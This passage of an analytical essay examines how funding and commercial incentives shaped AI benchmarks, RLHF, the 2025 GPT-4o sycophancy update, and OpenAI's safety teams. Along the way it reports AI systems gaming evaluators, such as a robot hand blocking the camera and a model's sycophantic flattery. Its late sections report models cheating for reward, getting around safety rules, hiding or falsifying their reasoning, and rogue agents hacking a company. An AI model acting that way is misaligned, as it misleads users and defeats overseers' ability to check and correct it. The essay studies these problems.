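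Their proposed mechanism involves careers as much as funding. If researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the top score, their safest choice is to make small improvements to a method that already works. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, summarises their account of how several other approaches faded after deep learning took off around 2014. Deep learning suited the benchmarks because researchers could reliably raise its scores by using more data and computing power.

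It is hard to tell how much of this was a loss. Methods also disappear because better ones replace them, which sponsors should usually welcome. Neural networks are a particularly difficult case, because benchmarks may have helped to keep them out of favour, but their supporters later used benchmark results to win people over. Earlier researchers also had less data and much slower computers, so more patient sponsors might not have made neural networks succeed many years sooner.

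Koch and Peterson recognise that their history is awkward for defenders of patient funding. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* describes AI's success as a "compelling challenge" to the belief that science needs basic, exploratory research to progress. The field has advanced enormously while mostly pursuing higher scores, which is good evidence that common-task evaluation can produce rapid progress on what it measures, but little evidence about problems that nobody has found a way to score.

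### What a score can show

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together make a test-set score a good estimate of how a model will perform on new cases. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on it. The test cases must be independent samples from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough of them.

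Harpy's result does fairly well on the last condition. It misunderstood about nine of 184 sentences. If these were a random sample, its true error rate was probably between about 3 and 9 percent, so it is unlikely to have met the target by luck. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate was based on only two errors in 22 sentences, and its true rate could plausibly have been 20 percent.

The second condition is the problem, because Harpy's test sentences came from five people reading requests for AI abstracts in a restricted grammar. The score is a reasonable estimate of how well Harpy would do on more sentences of that kind from those people. To decide whether computers could now understand speech, people needed further evidence that the result would carry over to other voices, subjects and ways of talking. Reddy and Heilmeier could have accepted every number and still disagreed about whether it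 would.

Common-task evaluation fixes the sample in advance, but it does not ensure that the sample represents what the sponsor cares about. Raji and colleagues point out that the early tasks were practical and narrow, so people could check the test against its intended use. They object to later benchmarks that are presented as measures of something as broad as "language understanding" but are built from whatever tasks were convenient to collect. Tests of model safety can have the same weakness.

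Later practice also loosened the first condition. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, while machine learning researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years. In theory, this should have ruined the results, since people could adapt their models to the test. The book calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked anyway. That history is less reassuring when a company has a lot of money riding on its score.

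*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives two recent examples. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's team had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit" by using different models on different benchmarks. The other example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The two organisations kept this arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but unlike Wayne's teams, it had funded the test it was taking.

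## Safety methods that also improved products

Companies have an obvious reason to pay for safety research that also improves their products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version as safety research in 2017. They changed their test of whether it worked before OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later.

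### The backflip and the robot hand

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Somebody normally has to write the formula for the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. If the formula is slightly wrong, the system may score well without doing what anyone wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human comparisons:

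1. The system tries things in a video game or a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The system practises to earn higher scores from the reward model, while the person goes on comparing new clips.

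If the reward model gives clip A a score of *a* and clip B a score of *b*, it predicts that

chance of the person preferring A = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal scores mean each option has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the person's real choices as well as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

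The reward model could then score behaviour that nobody had watched, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the same task and got a clumsier backflip.

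Paul Christiano, who worked on the project at OpenAI, wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems whose work they could not easily judge, probably with help from other AI systems. He later wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. He hoped that a working version would change their minds.

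A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. This was easy because the researchers knew what a real grasp looked like. Such a problem would be much harder to fix if nobody could tell a good result from one that only looked good.

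### From summaries to customers' requests

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. After training on 60,000 human comparisons, the models summarised articles mostly by copying whole sentences. The labelers who made the comparisons preferred these summaries to ones people had written. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to judge accuracy, in which case the models had learned to suit that shortcut.

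OpenAI's next attempt went better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained labelers more carefully and had models summarize Reddit posts. Labelers preferred summaries from a fairly small model trained on feedback over the Reddit users' own summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

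The researchers also tested the effect of training harder and harder against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the reward model was giving higher scores to summaries that people liked less. To limit this, they reduced the reward when the summarizing model's output drifted too far from the original model's.

In 2022 the method reached OpenAI's customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wanted to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, into something that would do as people asked. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to a request for a story with several more requests for stories. The team hired about 40 contractors and used prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers:

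1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. A reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts.
3. The model practised on another 31,000 prompts to earn higher scores from the reward model.

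When the resulting model, InstructGPT, was the same size as GPT-3, labelers preferred its answers 85 percent of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model with feedback took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, but it was no less biased. It gave about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic.

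### How the test changed

Researchers counted human preferences in both 2017 and 2022, but for different reasons. In 2017 they used the preferences to help show that people could teach a system a goal they could recognise but not write down. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues were still particularly interested in extending the method to tasks where people can't easily judge the result. For InstructGPT, in 2022, the main measure was how often labelers preferred its answers on prompts from customers.

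Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were implicitly training the model to do what customers valued, and that a customer might want people to spend as long as possible on its platform even if those people didn't want to. They also acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They had earlier asked labelers whether answers were potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answers.

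OpenAI kept working on the original question after some of the researchers turned to products. By Christiano's account, his team improved the summarisation work until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to products under Ryan Lowe and became a separate team. Others studied how AI could help people with tasks too big to judge directly, such as summarising whole books.

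It is also unclear how much of the pivot came from OpenAI's management. Christiano doesn't mention anyone ordering it, and the researchers had their own reasons for wanting to work with real customers. Ouyang and colleagues argued that earlier safety research had been rather abstract, and that using a method in a real product showed whether it worked. OpenAI's commercial aims probably drew more people into the product work, but they redirected research much less forcefully than DARPA did when it cancelled SRI's robot.

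### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For a few years, making ChatGPT more pleasing and making it better behaved could look like much the same task. The two goals diverged on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The updated model was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators", and the robot hand exploited its evaluators in a similar way.

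OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

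An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If clicks count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 6.4 to 5.8. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 5.8. Only the weight has changed, and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the release:

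| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of its pre-release checks. The update had good metrics, but testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

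This is OpenAI's own account, but a company has little reason to claim falsely that it overrode its testers. Ryan Lowe, who had by then left OpenAI, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes him as saying that the company had never trained on such data before.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials went well. When the two kinds of evidence had disagreed, OpenAI had followed the one that measured immediate popularity, which was too short-term a measure of what users wanted. The company was not simply putting profit before safety, since a flattering chatbot might well have been bad for business in the end.

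The problem was also bigger than one update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders began getting puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem for the whole industry and had no easy fix.

### Whether commercial demand paid for safety

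Christiano still thinks the early work on human feedback was worthwhile. He argues that researchers need to solve the basic problems before they can make much progress on the harder ones, and that they learn more from building a flawed system than from arguing about how it might fail. More ambitious proposals use the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and still have to learn from that person's judgements, which are expensive to collect.

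On this view, commercial use is mostly good, because companies now pay to improve a technique that safety researchers need anyway. But companies may not use a safety method that makes a model much worse at its job. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss in performance an "alignment tax". InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and the researchers removed most of that gap by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the final stage.

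The main objection is that a method that makes AI more useful also makes it more profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that human feedback wasn't very important to companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He also thought that holding back useful methods would mostly delay progress and make it more sudden later.

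Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and he attributed most of that effect to human feedback. He had been warning for two years that such work removed "commercialization bottlenecks". Christiano thought the bigger causes were that ChatGPT was easy to use and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

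The InstructGPT experiment offers some evidence of how much feedback adds to imitation. About 73 percent of the time, labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers. That difference is large enough to make the claim that imitation works "nearly as well" look too strong. Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model, which is close to what Habryka was worried about. However, labelers' preferences don't measure sales, and a chatbot trained only by imitation might still have been popular.

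Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than they first seemed to. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total that large, and guessed that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would do more harm than that, because much of it would go directly to building more general AI.

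Christiano also argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that other people would have developed the method anyway. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this "or something else equally good". That is plausible, but it weakens the case that the research did good as well as the case that it did harm. If companies were going to build it regardless, safety researchers could have left it to them and worked on the problems it wouldn't solve. Christiano answered that doing things sooner still matters, but this applies to the harms as well as the benefits.

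Christiano doesn't think all work on human feedback counts as safety research. He especially wants research on training AI to answer correctly when human overseers can't easily judge the answers. Customers are unlikely to pay enough for this, because they can't reward a company for correct answers if they can't tell which answers are correct.

### Safety scores that follow capability

If commercial and safety goals overlap, a company can report better safety scores just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen. Its title refers to passing off improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

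They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, science and common sense. They used a standard statistical method to combine each model's scores into one capability score, choosing the combination that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

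| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, scored to match human preferences | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users vote for | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
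| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. Tests of general capability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and the two tests of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, were about as closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues discuss the criticism that preference tests measure "business alignment", or how well a model does the tasks customers want.

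The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. Researchers often use the Brier score to test calibration, which means whether a model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent sure. But the score adds together two things:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects accuracy as well as calibration. For example, a model that is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. One that is always 80 percent confident and is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.07 despite its poor calibration, because it is right more often. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 percent for a measure of calibration alone.

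A safety improvement can be real even when scores on its benchmark correlate highly with general capabilities. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3 models of the same size, so model size can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues argue that a property probably needs less help from safety researchers if it improves as models get more capable. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

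The sycophancy result stands out because it came nine months before the GPT-4o update. More capable models were more sycophantic, so companies had some reason to expect that the problem would not go away by itself. The update doesn't confirm the correlation, because OpenAI blamed its reward signals, not the model's greater ability. The 26 models are now old, and the pattern may be different in newer ones.

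Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want to appeal to grant-makers, and people tend to assume that anything from a safety team is safety research. DARPA relabelled work in a similar way when it described general computer tools as a way to look up the depths of harbours. Asking people to use benchmarks properly hasn't prevented safetywashing. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind still reported its models' results on the clear questions as a measure of safety, although those results had a 77 percent correlation with capability.

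## Long-term safety teams inside AI companies

Companies kept paying for human feedback because it made chatbots better. They have much less reason to pay for research on controlling AI systems that nobody has built yet, because that research earns nothing now and needs chips and staff that could be improving the next product. A company that funds it must have some other reason, such as its mission or a fear of what it is building.

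OpenAI has opened and closed several long-term safety teams since 2023. Most of the public evidence about such teams comes from OpenAI, partly because so many of its former staff have spoken publicly, so this evidence may not apply well to other companies.

### The promise of July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), such systems could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. Existing methods such as human feedback depend on people judging what a system does, and people could not reliably judge something much smarter than themselves.

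The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then give it a vast amount of computing power and let it do much of the remaining research. To be able to trust this system, the team would:

1. train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the answers;
2. search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings;
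3. deliberately train some models to misbehave and check that its methods caught them.

OpenAI gave the team a four-year deadline and a written test of success, neither of which was tied to revenue. To pass, a solution had to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute, or computing power, in practice means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and product teams need the same chips.

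### What the team received

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled training examples for GPT-4, and GPT-4 then did the tasks better than the weaker model. This was encouraging, but GPT-4 had already learned from a lot of human writing about such tasks, while a superhuman system might have to do things that no person has written about.

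The team's more ambitious ideas needed more chips than it could get. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" computing in between. Kahn's sources said that the team's budget never came close to the promised 20 percent and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

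Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team, ten months into its planned four years, and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or company shares, and some may have had grievances. But Leike complained of the same shortage under his own name, when OpenAI still threatened in its exit agreements to take back the shares of people who criticised it.

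### Why nobody could check the promise

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose, for example, that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 units of computing a year, and that its total doubled every year. Over the four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 altogether.

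| What "20 percent" means | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 amount, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same, but mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

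The research gets fifteen times as much computing in the top row as in the bottom two. The words "secured to date" rule out the top row, but that reading was an easy mistake to make. The South China Morning Post's headline described the mission as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

If OpenAI meant the schedule in the bottom row, a team that had received one unit by May 2024 had received its full share so far, and nobody could show before July 2027 that the company had broken its promise. Kahn's conclusion that OpenAI "never delivered" is therefore a little too strong. But that schedule is hard to believe, because a company that planned to hand over most of the computing in the fourth year had no obvious reason to keep this from the team, and even less reason to close the team in the first year.

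OpenAI was also vague about who could use the computing power. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". If teaching ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests counts as a contribution, the company could reach 20 percent without using any of that computing power for research on superhuman systems.

OpenAI could have promised a set number of chip-hours each quarter for specified kinds of research and let an outside auditor see the records. That promise would have been easy to check, and therefore unattractive to a company that doesn't know how many chips its products will need next year.

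### How OpenAI replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, answered Leike the next day. They wrote that making a new technology safe "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). They also said that they didn't yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (*Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*).

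Kahn took the reply to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future ones safe. The text only partly supports this reading, because Altman and Brockman asked for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing" but also promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales". If Kahn was right, this was a shift towards work with a nearer deadline, since testing a current model produces results before the next release.

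Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee under Altman. Its job was to make recommendations about safety and security decisions, so someone else would still have to do the research. Fortune (2024) misleadingly described the committee as a new team with the same job as the old one.

In a July 2024 letter, US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20 percent promise and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. OpenAI answered that it would keep the promise, NDTV reported. Altman then wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company".

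In 2023 OpenAI promised the 20 percent of computing for aligning superintelligent systems, and described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. By August 2024 both kinds of work seemed to count towards the 20 percent. This resembled relabelling, except that the sponsor redescribed its own promise, in broader terms that made it easier to keep.

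### What ended the team

Leike blamed products, but office politics and a general shortage of chips could also explain a good deal.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Altman. Sutskever voted to fire him and told him the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had even more trouble getting chips after this. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

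One source disagreed and said the team had been short of chips from the start. This version is arguably worse for OpenAI. If managers were already refusing the team chips while the chief scientist was leading it and in good standing, his later disgrace can't be the main explanation for the shortage.

The shortage of chips is harder to rule out as the reason for the refusals. Every AI company wanted more chips in 2023, and OpenAI may have refused requests from its product teams too. Kahn's sources described only the refusals to Superalignment. Without figures for other teams, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was making a judgement about Superalignment or every team was short of chips.

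I would still expect most sponsors in OpenAI's position to have kept the team if they had cared mainly about the test they announced.

Nobody at OpenAI said that the research had failed, and its deadline was still three years away. The company could have appointed new leaders. This was probably redirection, though the quarrel over Altman's firing may have hastened it.

Moving people to other teams also preserves less than it seems to if they then leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had once worked on long-term risks had left in the past several months. This was one person's estimate, and Kokotajlo had himself resigned after losing trust in the company's leaders.

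### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. The economists moved to a new chief economist's group around that time, and the others joined various teams.

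Brundage's departure looks much less like a mismatch. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to be more independent and had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He didn't complain that he had been refused resources. NBC DFW reported that OpenAI told CNBC it fully supported his decision.

But the sponsor's interests did affect what Brundage could do. He found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important, because so many people examined whatever OpenAI put out. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, but OpenAI's had become too much for him. He also wrote that no frontier company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. If they agreed, they closed the team while believing that its subject still needed work.

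Brundage was arranging to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam had begun to build a few weeks earlier. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. In early 2026 OpenAI closed that team too, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Any project that went from Brundage's team to Achiam's therefore needed a third team within about sixteen months.

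OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the closure to routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work in their new jobs. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the spokesperson couldn't say which teams they had joined. The explanation is plausible, because young companies often reorganise and seven people is a small team, but it can't be checked without knowing where the staff went.

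### Spreading safety work or shrinking it

Google and Meta have also broken up or scattered safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) summarised both sides of the argument. The companies said that safety work should happen throughout the company rather than in an isolated team. Critics said that a dedicated team was the best way to get resources and a say in decisions.

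The companies have a good point about products. For example, OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance might have done more good before the sycophantic GPT-4o update if they had worked directly with the people who trained the model.

This argument is weaker for long-term research. The team that runs today's chatbot is responsible for fixing its faults, but no product team is responsible for working out how to control a superhuman system. If a company spreads the researchers working on that problem among product teams, their new managers will have little reason to give them time for it.

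When a company breaks up a long-term safety team, the simplest way to tell whether the team's research has spread to other teams or shrunk is to count the hours spent on it. Suppose the team had 25 people, and a year later 20 of them still work at the company and spend a quarter of their time on the old questions. That equals the work of five people, so the research has shrunk by four-fifths. The company could still truthfully say that it had dismissed nobody and that its safety staff were doing similar work.

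Another useful check is how much computing power a team gets, because researchers can't run many experiments without it. It also matters who decides the researchers' promotions. If their manager has a product launch coming up, they will probably be working on that product in the weeks before it. Companies have all of this information and could publish it without revealing much about how their models work.

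In August 2026, OpenAI also closed its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. The team had monitored catastrophic risks, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, linked the closure to worries about weaker oversight as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's rogue AI agents had earlier hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Spreading Preparedness's duties may have made more sense than spreading Superalignment's, because Preparedness dealt with risks from models the company was about to release, but the timing was poor.

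### Safety groups that grew and releases that waited

Some evidence points the other way. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their group had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. The group could still have become a smaller part of the company if the rest of the company grew faster.

A delay is better evidence, because the company gives something up. Anthropic has said that it had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It had no large business to protect at the time. In November 2026, when it did, a spokesperson said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security work, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model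 learns from an enormous amount of data, so delaying it also delays what the company hopes to sell.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This is a weaker case until a release is delayed.

These examples are strong evidence that companies sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are weaker evidence of support for long-term research, since a company can delay a model to secure it against attackers while providing very little computing power for research on controlling superhuman systems.

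### What computing costs a company now

The pressure on safety teams depends partly on what else a company could do with its chips. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 gives an unusually clear view of this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported these figures from it:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
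| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers paying for the data its models processed. A chip can therefore either serve a paying customer or run a safety experiment. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing it had bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. When a company is buying extra chips at a high price, it must buy another at that price for every chip its safety researchers use.

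Anthropic had plenty of money, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its operating loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes.

The longer-term figures are more worrying for anyone who hopes to do research without a product. Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can comfortably afford this if it keeps growing fast. If growth slows much further, managers will have to look for savings. Price cuts and discounts had already taken about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

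OpenAI has been under pressure from investors for longer. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured into a more ordinary company, with no cap on investors' profits (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). It restructured, and the nonprofit kept a 26 percent stake. OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings, removing the word "safely".

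Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The missing word is weak evidence about research, and OpenAI still refers to safety elsewhere. The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which seems more important here. OpenAI had used that phrase to describe how it meant to judge its own work, and the phrase was no longer true after the new investment.

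### Models that staff are afraid to release

By November 2026, controlling very capable models had become a present problem as well as a long-term one. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

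The sources gave two main technical reasons. Models that learn by trial and error get better at earning reward by cheating, and sometimes get around safety rules to do it. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning models write before they answer, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully" and many existing methods would then stop working. OpenAI had given much the same warning when it set up Superalignment.

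Some staff feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous, and nobody knows what share of the two companies' employees agreed with them. But some of the companies' leaders had voiced similar worries in public. Altman had praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had quoted an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

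A company earns nothing from the public on a model it is afraid to release, so research on controlling such models now has a possible commercial payoff that Superalignment lacked in 2023. This could bring the sponsor's test of success closer to the researchers' test. If the Superalignment team had lasted longer, it might not have solved the problem by now, but its work would have been easier to justify to a product manager.

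The companies may also find ways to profit from models they don't fully control, which would give them less reason to pay for safety research. For example, some people favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself.

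## Government safety institutes under new mandates

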